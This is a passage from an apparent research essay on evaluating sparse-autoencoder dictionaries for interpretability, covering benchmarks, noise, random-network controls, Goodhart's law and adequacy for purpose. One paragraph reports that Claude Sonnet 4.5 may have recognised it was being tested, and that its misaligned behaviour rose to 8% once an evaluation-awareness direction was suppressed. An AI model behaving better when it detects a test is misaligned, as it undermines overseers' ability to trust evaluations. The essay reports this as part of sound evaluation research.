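Chanin used the same artificial data to test the tests. The audit included 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and a perfect dictionary that contained the 4,096 most common units and reported their exact strengths. One measure of quality pairs each latent with a different true unit, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

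$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left|w_j \cdot d_i\right|$$

Here w_j is a latent's direction, d_i is the direction of its paired unit, and n is the number of pairs. Each latent must be paired with a different unit, so duplicates don't count twice. If two latents both have a similarity of 0.9 with the unit for French and 0.1 with the unit for German, the score is 0.5, not 0.9.

Chanin then built artificial versions of the tasks, such as detecting whether a given unit is active, and compared the ranking of the SAEs on each task with their ranking by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The number of latents used is in brackets:

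| Task | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for one common unit | 0.70 (1) | 0.76 (4) | 0.49 (16) |
| Probing for a combination of common units | 0.48 (1) | 0.68 (4) | 0.87 (16) |
| TPP on common units | −0.03 (10) | 0.46 (100) | 0.60 (500) |
| TPP on rarer units | 0.42 (10) | 0.75 (100) | 0.71 (500) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10) | −0.15 (100) | −0.64 (500) |

Probing did reasonably well, but it helps little in comparing good dictionaries. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single units with an accuracy above 0.99, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

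TPP scores with ten latents were unrelated to quality on the common units, but were more strongly related to quality on rarer units, which an SAE with 4,096 latents presumably has no room for. Chanin meant the rarer units as a control, on which scores should not have tracked quality.

SCR's correlation is fairly high, at 0.65, when it removes ten latents, but the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin does not explain why, but the fixed number of latents may be responsible. A perfect dictionary represents a single unwanted unit with one latent, so removing nine others can only do harm. A worse dictionary might spread the unwanted unit over ten latents and lose less when SCR removes them. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative when SCR removes hundreds of latents, and it suggests that the fixed number is a bigger problem than the idea of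 removing a spurious signal.

The correlations also depend on the artificial data. On three altered versions of the data, in which units were more common, less common or more variable in strength, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each of these figures comes from only five trained SAEs, so much of the variation could be due to chance.

### Noise, training and disagreement between tests

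A test that tracks quality on average can still be too noisy for comparing two particular dictionaries. Chanin ran each SAEBench test on the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\, s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The factor t, about 2.78, allows for the uncertainty in estimating s from only five runs.

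This gives the 0.035 threshold for probing with one latent, where s was 0.009. In Korznikov and colleagues' headline figures, the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by only 0.03, so the baseline's apparent success may partly reflect a noisy test. For TPP with 20 latents, the smallest reliable difference was about 0.06, more than the SAE's whole score of 0.045.

These thresholds apply to fixed SAEs, so people who compare designs also have to allow for chance in training. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three random seeds for each. On several tests, including probing with one latent and TPP with 10 or 20, a different version scored best for each seed. Only seven of the 34 scores clearly distinguished the versions: four measures of reconstruction, RAVEL's combined score, and two scores from a variant of probing that uses the 113 datasets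 collected by Kantamneni and colleagues.

That variant performed best overall. Its standard deviation on a fixed SAE was only 0.001 to 0.002, and it distinguished very different SAEs better than the other task scores did. Chanin credits the larger number of datasets and a more careful way of training the classifiers. But the evidence that it tracks true units is indirect, because it uses datasets of real text and so cannot be run on artificial activations. Like all probing, it also ignores the directions, so it gave exactly the same score to the original SAE and the one with shuffled directions.

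Chanin also followed the scores of four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 50 or more latents removed, TPP scores fell during training for all four. With ten or fewer removed, they rose for all four, and with 20 they rose slightly for three. SCR scores fell for all four with 50 or more latents removed, and for two even with ten.

Chanin considers a falling score clearly wrong, because it implies that an SAE gets worse with training. This assumes that more training brings the latents closer to the true units. But training for sparsity encourages feature absorption, so an SAE might reconstruct better over time while its concepts become harder to remove cleanly. In that case, a falling score could be correct. The case against SCR and TPP is stronger where their scores also failed to track known units, as SCR's did with 100 or more latents.

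If all these tests measured the same quality, they should rank dictionaries in similar orders. Among the four SAEs that Chanin trained for longest, which differ in design and sparsity, the average rank correlation between scores was 0.44. Among the four versions of the Matryoshka SAE, it was only 0.08. In one case, the rankings from probing with one latent and with ten latents had a correlation of −0.4. Noise explains some of the disagreement among similar SAEs, but the tests may also measure different things. Either way, the SAE that scores best on one test may not score best on the others, and most improvements to SAE designs are small.

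### SAEs for networks with random weights

Another control trains ordinary SAEs on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if SAEs score as well on it as on a trained network, their scores cannot be evidence that they found learned units. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another model wrote a description of each latent and used it to judge which highlighted tokens really activated the latent.

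In the larger models, these judgments were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. In another control, the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and accuracy fell almost to chance. The latents in the random networks were therefore responding to something real in the text, mostly to one or a few particular tokens each. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, but those in the random networks did not.

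Part of the explanation may be that random layers preserve structure that is already in their input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z contains their strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can find latents for individual words in a network that does no useful computation on them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in toy examples that random networks may make their inputs look sparser.

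The latents in a random network are not necessarily wrong, though. If the network only passes on which words are present, latents for words describe it accurately, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. Their result shows that good descriptions are not evidence of complex, learned concepts, but it does not show that an SAE with the wrong units would get good descriptions.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar control with more of SAEBench's tests on Pythia-1B. SAEs for the trained network did much better than SAEs for the random one on probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. On TPP, the SAEs for the random network scored higher. They advise against giving this result much weight, because TPP measures drops in classifier accuracy, and the classifiers started out less accurate on the random network. Classifiers that used the whole activation were 84% accurate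 there, compared with 94% on the trained network.

The contrast was sharper in medical imaging. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used about 910,000 CT and MRI images and two trained image networks: BiomedParse, which specialises in medical images, and the general-purpose DINOv3. Their control was BiomedParse with random weights. With the best settings, classifiers that identified anatomy from SAE latents reached an AUC of about 0.82 for BiomedParse and 0.85 for DINOv3, but only 0.61 to 0.65 for the random network. Some SAEs for the random network still explained over 90% of the variance.

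They also measured whether the ten images that activate a latent most strongly show the same few organs. Scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.71 for DINOv3 and from 0.04 to 0.20 for the random network. The trained BiomedParse ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, so some of its SAEs scored no better than those for the random network. Similarly, according to Heap and colleagues, the SAEs in the 2024 chess study found considerably more structure in trained networks than in random ones.

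Task scores depend on what a network has learned, often much more than scores for reconstruction or automated descriptions do. But this is partly because a random network's activations contain less usable information, so any classifier would do worse with them. Comparisons with a random network can show that an SAE preserves what a trained network has learned, but not that it divides this information into the right units, since the trained network's activations would contain the same information however an SAE divided them.

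### Whether the tests or the dictionaries are at fault

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". This is a fair reading of the frozen baselines, because a trained SAE may have found many of the network's units even though a partly random one scores nearly as well.

But anyone who defends SAEs in this way can no longer cite high scores as evidence for them. If probing cannot distinguish a trained dictionary from one with random directions, a good probing score is no reason to believe that the trained dictionary has the right directions. The defence also can't explain the results on artificial data, where researchers compared latents with the true units directly. SAEs explained 71% of the variance but missed over 90% of the units, which was a fault in the dictionaries. The test was at fault in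 another case, where a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 imperfect ones.

It is uncertain how far the failures on artificial data carry over to language models. A language model's features may be less crowded than those in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, which would make them easier to find. They may also not be simple directions, in which case even a design that succeeds on artificial data could fail on language models.

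Korznikov and colleagues recommend that researchers who present high scores as evidence of the right units train the three frozen baselines on the same data and report the gap on each test. A large and consistent gap would show that a high score is hard to get with partly random units, but it would not rule out every wrong dictionary. For example, Leask and colleagues' dictionary with one latent for each coloured shape has the wrong units but no random parts, so it could easily beat the frozen baselines.

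## Is "good for a purpose" a definite standard?

Someone who doubts that high scores reveal the right units can still say that one dictionary is better than another for some purpose. But "better for a purpose" is a definite standard only if people who agree on all the facts about two dictionaries must also agree on which is better for that purpose.

### How the best dictionary changes with the task

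None of the seven SAE designs in SAEBench scored best on every test. Matryoshka SAEs came closest, with the best scores for absorption, probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP at L0 values between about 40 and 200, according to Karvonen and colleagues. But their advantage often disappeared at higher L0 values, and they preserved the language model's predictions less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The basic ReLU design scored worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and loss recovered, but did about as well as the others at unlearning.

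Matryoshka SAEs give up some accuracy by design. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train them to minimise the summed errors of several nested dictionaries. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. In their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, m takes five values, from 2,048 to 65,536.

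The earlier example of the word "short", whose activation is s + w, shows how this discourages feature absorption. Suppose the latent for s ("starts with S") is among the first 2,048 and the latent for the word itself is not. The smallest dictionary then has a squared error of 1 if the s latent is active, because only w is missing, and 2 if it is inactive. An ordinary SAE avoids this extra error because a latent for s + w can reconstruct both parts when the s latent is inactive.

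At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations and a BatchTopK SAE explained 72%. The Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate was 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK, and it needed one latent per first letter where BatchTopK needed three. It also took about 50% longer to train. The lower explained variance and longer training are worth accepting for someone who wants latents for general concepts, but not for someone who needs the closest possible reconstruction.

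The best size and sparsity also depend on the test:

| Score | Effect of a larger dictionary | L0 that tends to score best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | High |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Low |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka | High |
| SCR | Worse in most designs, generally better for Matryoshka | Moderate |
| TPP | Worse in most designs | High, often above 400 |
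| Probing with one latent | Little difference | Moderate |

Which tasks an SAE does well on depends partly on its layer. Karvonen and colleagues also tested Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Unlearning worked best at earlier layers and scored near zero at the last layer tested, while probing scores were higher at later layers.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable compromise. But when they first announced the suite, they wrote that no single configuration is ideal and that a combined score would hide the trade-offs. The metrics also differ in scale and noise, so a plain average would arbitrarily give some more influence than others.

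### Equal error, unequal damage

Reconstruction error measures how much of an activation a dictionary loses, but not which part. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two codes can have the same error and sparsity even though each is better than the other for a different linear probe.

A small example is enough to show this. Suppose a network produces two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a dictionary has one latent for each axis. Code A stores the first activation exactly and halves the second, giving (0, 0.5). Code B halves the first and stores the second exactly. Both have a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25, and both use one active latent per activation. (Deshpande's own example enlarges a coordinate instead of halving it, but the reasoning is the same.)

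To measure what each code preserves, we train a new probe on its reconstructions. The probe is a ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Given n activations x_i with targets y_i, it chooses the weights w that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|_2^2$$

Here n is 2, and we set λ to 0.5. Suppose the target is 0 for the first activation and 1 for the second. If a code stores the second activation as (0, t), the best probe predicts t²/(t² + 1) for it. On the original activation, t is 1 and the prediction is 0.5. With code A, t is 0.5 and the prediction falls to 0.2. We call the squared change, 0.09, the damage to this target. Code A does no damage to the opposite target, which is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. For code B, the two results are swapped.

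The table adds code C, which shrinks both activations a little so that its total error is also 0.25, and code D, which halves both.

| Code | First activation | Second activation | Squared error | Damage to first target | Damage to second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| C | (0.646, 0) | (0, 0.646) | 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
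| D | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Code A is better than D, since it does less damage to one target and no more to the other. Codes B and C are also better than D. But the table gives no basis for ranking A, B and C against one another, so the codes have only a partial order.

Weighting the tasks turns this into a complete ranking. Suppose the first target has weight p and the second has weight 1 − p. The average damage is then 0.09(1 − p) for A, 0.09p for B, and 0.042 for C whatever p is. Code A is best if p is above about 0.53, B is best if p is below about 0.47, and C is best in between. Every weighting gives a definite answer, but we can't determine from the activations which weighting to use.

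Deshpande gives a general test for any two dictionaries. The damage that dictionary 2 does to a target y, minus the damage that dictionary 1 does, can be written as

$$y^\top Q\, y$$

where the matrix Q depends on the two sets of reconstructions. Dictionary 1 is at least as good for every target only if Q has no negative eigenvalues. If Q has both positive and negative eigenvalues, each dictionary wins on some targets. With code A as dictionary 1 and code B as dictionary 2, the eigenvalues are 0.09 and −0.09.

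A comparison between real SAEs can also have no definite winner. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. One SAE in each pair had the ordinary loss, and the other had an added penalty for changing what ridge probes would predict. Their reconstruction errors were almost the same, but the penalty reduced the average damage to probes by 10.6% to 11.4%. On randomly chosen targets, the SAE with the penalty did clearly less damage in 67% to 69% of cases but clearly more in 9% to 10%. GPT-2 was also 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with that SAE's reconstructions than with the ordinary SAE's at completing sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with the right name.

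The ranking depends on the method used to read the code as well as on the targets. Without the penalty on large weights, a probe could double its weight on a halved coordinate and predict as well as before, so codes A to D would all be equally good.

### When the answer is definite

These results are a problem for anyone who calls a dictionary good without saying for what, but they don't rule out a definite answer once someone specifies the task and the method. Parker illustrates how much there is to specify with a model of storm surges, the local rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. The purpose is to predict whether the surge at particular places will exceed hazardous levels within 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow a set method. The circumstances include a climate like today's and electricity for the computers. Given all this, the model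 either would or would not make success very likely, and this is true even if nobody ever uses it.

A claim about a dictionary can be equally exact. Suppose a chatbot operator wants to catch at least 95% of harmful requests while flagging at most 1% of harmless ones. The operator will use 1,000 labelled prompts to choose 20 of the dictionary's latents by difference in means and train a classifier on them. The alternative is a dense probe trained on the same prompts. If two evaluators disagree about whether this procedure is very likely to reach the target and do at least as well as the dense probe, more trials can show who is right.

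The operator still has to decide what counts as harmful and how likely success has to be. Parker notes that stated purposes often allow several interpretations, and that the required likelihood can depend on the stakes. Both decisions are about what the operator needs and don't require an opinion about the dictionary.

Parker also distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability. If a scientist reaches the right conclusion with a poor method, the model was adequate on that occasion, even if the same method would usually fail. Task-relative adequacy requires reliability, which has two easily confused versions for dictionaries. Someone who downloads a trained SAE needs that particular dictionary to work, while someone who plans to train a new SAE needs the design to produce a good dictionary from most random starting points. A design that doesn't do this could still produce one excellent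 SAE.

A tool is either adequate or not, but Parker allows fitness to come in degrees. One tool is fitter than another if it reliably achieves a higher level of the same goal. The tools needn't be used in the same way, so we can compare 20 latents with a dense probe, or a steered model with a prompted one, as long as we rank the outcomes by the same rule.

This view could be criticized for blaming a tool for other people's mistakes. Parker replies that the verdict applies only to that use of the tool, and that the best remedy may be to improve the method. For example, a better way of choosing latents alone raised the SAEs' score in AxBench's detection test.

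Climate scientists already evaluate models for particular purposes. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other variables. They didn't need to decide which models were best overall.

A question can have a definite answer that is hard to find. In a later handbook chapter, Parker lists obstacles to evaluating models, such as limited observations and models whose inner workings are hard to examine, and concludes that confident verdicts on a model's quality are sometimes difficult to reach. Likewise, noise in SAEBench's scores makes it hard to tell which of two similar dictionaries is better for a task, but that doesn't mean neither is better.

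### Whether the choice of tasks is arbitrary

If the verdict depends on the tasks, it may be as arbitrary as the choice of tasks. SCR and TPP each use two text datasets, biographies and Amazon reviews, and nothing about neural networks makes these the right ones to use. Chanin cites a 2021 study in which Dehghani and colleagues averaged scores over different subsets of SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks for comparing models. The choice of subset substantially changed the models' ranking.

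For someone with a job to do, the job determines the task, so the choice isn't arbitrary. People may still need different things from the same tool. One company might need a monitor for harmful requests to avoid false accusations, while another might need it to avoid missing threats. The two companies will then set different passing marks, and each will get a definite answer about whether the monitor meets its own. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that scientific assessment can accommodate such practical and ethical concerns by including them among the goals.

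This reply doesn't help researchers who compare SAE designs for general use, because they have no particular job in mind. They can, however, work out how much the weighting matters. At an L0 of 40, BatchTopK is 2 percentage points better than Matryoshka on variance explained and 44 points worse on absorption. If a point on one measure is treated as equal to a point on the other before weighting, BatchTopK is better overall only when variance explained gets more than about 96% of the weight. Few people would choose that weighting, so most would prefer the Matryoshka SAE on these two measures. For codes A and B, by contrast, the better code changes when p crosses 0.5.

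The choice of tasks is thus a serious problem for only some comparisons. It is likely to matter most when the designs being compared are very similar, as in much of the work on improving SAEs.

### When a benchmark becomes a target

A measure can stop being informative once people try to improve it (Goodhart's law). For example, SAE designs became better at reconstruction at a given L0 while many of their latents still failed to activate on some relevant inputs because of absorption. Task scores could also become uninformative if people optimize for them.

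One cause is luck. Suppose 20 dictionaries are equally good, and a researcher tests each once on probing with one latent. The best of 20 independent scores will be about 1.87 standard deviations above their average. Chanin's figure for the standard deviation is 0.009, so the best score will be about 0.017 above average, and the researcher will seem to have found an improvement. Testing the highest-scoring dictionary again with new random seeds removes this advantage.

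Repeating a test can't correct a systematic flaw in it. For example, a researcher who developed SAEs to maximise SCR might end up with SAEs that match the known units in artificial data less well, since a perfect dictionary scores lower on SCR than many imperfect ones. In Chanin's view, unreliable benchmarks lead researchers to work on changes that only appear to be improvements, and real improvements can go unnoticed.

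However, this is an objection to treating a benchmark as the purpose. If the purpose is to filter French texts and a developer's changes make the filter catch more of them, the changes are real improvements. The problem arises when the developer improves the score on a test set but the filter does no better on the texts people need to sort. The standard is still definite, but the benchmark has become poor evidence of whether a dictionary meets it.

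Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends a method that depends on such evidence. Its 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, advises researchers to measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the safety problems they ultimately want to solve. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, broadly agrees but objects that the team does not explain how a researcher would notice that progress on a proxy task had stopped reflecting progress on the safety problem.

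The review also describes a case in which researchers did detect a misleading score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a test, but it may have recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to 8%. If the test had been sound, the subtraction should not have changed the result. Chanin checked SAE benchmarks in a similar way, by shuffling a dictionary's directions.

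They can also keep some data out of development. Deshpande decided in advance to use the smallest strength of the new penalty that reduced damage to probes by at least 10% and raised the reconstruction error by no more than 1%. After applying this rule to short training runs, Deshpande trained three new pairs of SAEs and tested them on activations that hadn't been used to choose the strength. The improvement of about 11% is therefore unlikely to be due to a lucky setting.

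The Matryoshka results are also fairly safe from this problem. The training loss contains only reconstruction errors, so the SAEs could not learn the answers to the tests. Bussmann and colleagues used the evaluation scores to choose between fixed and random sizes for the nested dictionaries. But the two versions scored almost the same, so this choice can't explain a difference as large as the one between 0.05 and 0.49.

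### Why not build a probe for every task

Supervised methods and prompting have usually outperformed SAEs when people know what they are looking for. If a purpose-built method always does better, nobody needs a decomposition for any purpose, and judging decompositions by their usefulness seems pointless.

Such a result would be bad for dictionaries, but the standard would still be definite. Whether a dictionary is adequate for a task depends partly on how it compares with the alternatives, so a dictionary that performs worse than a probe on every task would be inadequate for every task.

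The evidence doesn't go that far. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose results are among the most negative, list three earlier cases in which SAEs helped with a real task: removing gender bias from a classifier (SHIFT), identifying unwanted features in a model trained on people's preferences, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions. SHIFT had no labels for gender, and the regular-expression experiment had few labelled examples, so purpose-built methods were at a disadvantage in both. They are at an even greater disadvantage when nobody has thought of the concept to look for.

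These cases are only modest evidence, since Kantamneni and colleagues note that each is a single example and that the baselines varied in rigour. Their own experiments show the risk of relying on scattered wins. When data were scarce or unbalanced, their simulated practitioner chose an SAE probe on as many as 40 of the 113 datasets but gained nothing on average.

A decomposition could also be worthwhile because one dictionary can replace many probes. If training the dictionary costs F, building a probe for one task costs p, and using the dictionary for one task costs q, the dictionary is cheaper after

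$$n > \frac{F}{p - q}$$

tasks. Suppose F is $5,000. If the dictionary saves $5 per task, it pays for itself after 1,000 tasks. If it saves only one cent, it needs 500,000. Savings may well be that small for simple concepts, since the labelled examples in AxBench cost less than a cent per concept.

F is zero for someone who downloads a public SAE, so any saving per task is enough to justify using it. But there may be no saving, because k-sparse probing needs labels, as dense probing does. The argument from reuse is strongest when people can use the dictionary without labels, or when labels are expensive.

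The DeepMind team advises trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and designing new ones only when those fail. This makes sense for someone with a single problem. But if every researcher compares methods on one problem at a time, nobody will count the work saved by using the same dictionary on a thousand problems.

### Tasks that nobody has thought of yet

Listed tasks test only a small part of what a dictionary contains. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised tests examine a fraction of each SAE's latents, because reliable labels exist for few of the concepts in a language model. So a dictionary could pass all of these tests and still fail a new one.

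Philosophers have debated a similar problem with scientific data. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, propose judging data by their adequacy for particular purposes, as Parker does with models. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, replies, using an example from microbiome research, that this can be a poor way to evaluate data when different people produce and use them. Public SAEs have the same problem, since the people who train them can't know everything others will use them for.

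A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a similar worry about research as a whole. The reader argues that people can hardly ever predict what the most important breakthroughs will be good for, and asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. If the reader is right, researchers who judge their tools only by present tasks could discard the most valuable ones.

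Judging by use can include future tasks, but a claim about them needs its own evidence. Parker describes how evaluators can get such evidence when they cannot test a model directly. For example, they can test a model of how radioactive material would spread after a nuclear reactor accident on other materials in other places, rather than wait for an accident. These tests provide weaker evidence if the available places are flat and the reactor stands among hills.

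For dictionaries, the closest equivalent is to hold out whole tasks. Researchers develop an SAE with one set of tasks and test the finished version on others. Suppose the new tasks are a random sample from some family, and the dictionary passes all N of them. With 95% confidence, the share of the family on which it would fail is then at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

where the approximation is good for large N. The limit is about 45% for 5 tasks and 2.6% for 113. It would be too optimistic to use the second figure for the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, because many of them overlap in subject. Deshpande sorted them into 60 families of concepts, and with N = 60 the limit is 4.9%. Even this assumes random sampling, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had gathered the datasets for other purposes and discarded some. The limit also applies only to tasks of the same kind.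 Passing many detection tasks tells us little about steering.

Deshpande's experiments show both the value and the limits of held-out tasks. On artificial data, Deshpande trained SAEs to protect a chosen family of targets, then tested them on new combinations from the same family. On these new targets, the median damage fell by 25%, from 0.176 to 0.133, and damage fell in all ten runs. But training a dictionary for one use did not improve it for every use. In a pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, the one trained with the new penalty did slightly worse at k-sparse probing with five latents, although the penalty was meant to protect probes on the whole reconstruction.

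Reconstruction error can provide some protection against the unexpected, because it doesn't depend on a list of tasks. Deshpande proves a limit on the damage to any target of length one:

$$\text{damage} \le \left(\frac{\|X\| + \|\hat{X}\|}{n\lambda}\right)^2 \|X - \hat{X}\|_F^2$$

The rows of X are the original activations, the rows of X̂ are the reconstructions, and ‖X‖ is the most that X can stretch a vector. The last factor is the total squared error. In the earlier example, the limit for code A is four times the error, or 1. This limit is useless, because the quantity it bounds would be only 0.25 even if the prediction of 0.5 were lost completely. If the error were 0.01, the limit would be at most 0.04 for every target, including ones nobody has thought of. The guarantee covers only ridge probes trained on whole reconstructions of the same activations, so it can't be used to tell whether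 a few latents will be enough to detect, remove or steer a concept.

Another fix is to require one dictionary to pass many different tasks. This prevents a developer from choosing a new size and sparsity for every test. It also removes the need to weight the tasks, because each has its own passing mark. Suppose the mark is damage of at most 0.05 on each target in the earlier example. Codes A and B each fail on one target, while code C passes on both with the same total error. A developer who didn't know which target people would need should therefore choose C. Passing many tasks is better evidence about new ones if the tasks differ, because the dictionary's errors can then no longer be confined to a part of the activation that the tests ignore.

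Bussmann and colleagues had a similar aim for Matryoshka SAEs. They wanted a single SAE to contain both broad and specific concepts, instead of following the usual advice to train and evaluate dictionaries of several sizes, which takes a lot of compute. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs score well on several kinds of task, and their scores mostly hold steady or improve as the dictionary grows. But a single SAE still decomposes only one layer, and unlearning and probing work best at different depths.

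Retraining could also change which tasks a dictionary is good for. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in another training run or at another level of sparsity. People who rely on one dictionary for many tasks would therefore have to repeat the tests after each retraining.

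## Whether judging by use gives up on one correct decomposition

Some researchers who judge dictionaries by use have stopped looking for one correct decomposition of a network. Others use task scores as evidence in the search, and still others have put the question aside without answering it. Judging by use can seem like giving up the search because two very different dictionaries can both be adequate for a task, whereas a network has at most one correct decomposition.

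### Three views of the network's units

On one view, a network has units of its own, and tasks help show whether a dictionary contains them. According to Leask and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a large enough SAE might find a set of "true features", although they left open whether networks consist of features. This hope matters for safety. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites earlier researchers who wanted to list every feature in a network, which might let them check, for example, that "a model will never lie". Passing a set of tasks can't support such a guarantee, because the network may have a feature for lying that none of the tasks involves.

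Paulo and Belrose think an SAE gives one of several useful decompositions. They see finding features as dividing the space of activations into useful categories that people can divide further. A dictionary for sorting news by subject could then have one latent for sport, while a dictionary for a sports archive could have one for each sport, and neither would be wrong.

Other researchers leave the question open. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team says it has moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on safety problems. It says it can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering will succeed, and it doesn't ask others to stop pursuing it. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary by task, but they also say they are uncertain whether the network has units of its own. Researchers can therefore give the same practical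 advice whether they think no correct decomposition exists or don't know.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A complete set includes everything the network represents, and an atomic unit cannot be split into smaller ones. To test completeness, they moved latents from one SAE into another, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

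Stitching works because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so an experimenter can add a term from a larger SAE and see whether the error falls. Suppose the activation is 3d₁ + 2d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the small SAE reconstructs only 3d₁, leaving a squared error of 4. Adding a latent that contributes 2d₂ reduces the error to 0, so that latent adds new information. If the added latent instead contributes another 3d₁, the error rises to 13, because the small SAE had already captured that information.

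Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers sorted them by direction. In GPT-2, they counted a latent from the larger SAE as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, while adding the others tended to increase it. One novel latent, which responded to the phrase "make sure", was in the SAE with 1,536 latents but not in the one with 768. On tokens where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher.

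Latents that are not novel can replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues moved in stages from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the others in groups. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. This alone doesn't rule out a complete dictionary, since a large enough SAE might have no novel latents left to add.

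### Splitting latents with a meta-SAE

Larger SAEs have a different problem, which is that some of their latents each resembled several latents in a smaller SAE, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To see whether large SAEs contain many such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a large SAE for GPT-2.

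The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's parts and picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues concluded that latents in larger SAEs are often not atomic.

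This is good evidence that many large-dictionary latents overlap with more general ones, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of them. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. If those directions average to about zero, the unexplained part of a typical direction is about two thirds as long as the whole direction. The Einstein latent may therefore contain something specific to Einstein. To output correct facts about Einstein, a network has to distinguish him from other famous German scientists, so Einstein could be one of its units even if the latent's direction overlaps with those for science and Germany.

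### How much the latents depend on chance

If SAEs found the network's own units, two SAEs trained in the same way should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this on one layer of Pythia-160M. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers first paired them. They used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once for the encoder's weights and once for the decoder's directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

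When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M in separate runs, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses some interpretable concepts. Overlap between SAEs increased with longer training, but it fell as dictionaries grew, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the conjecture about "true features".

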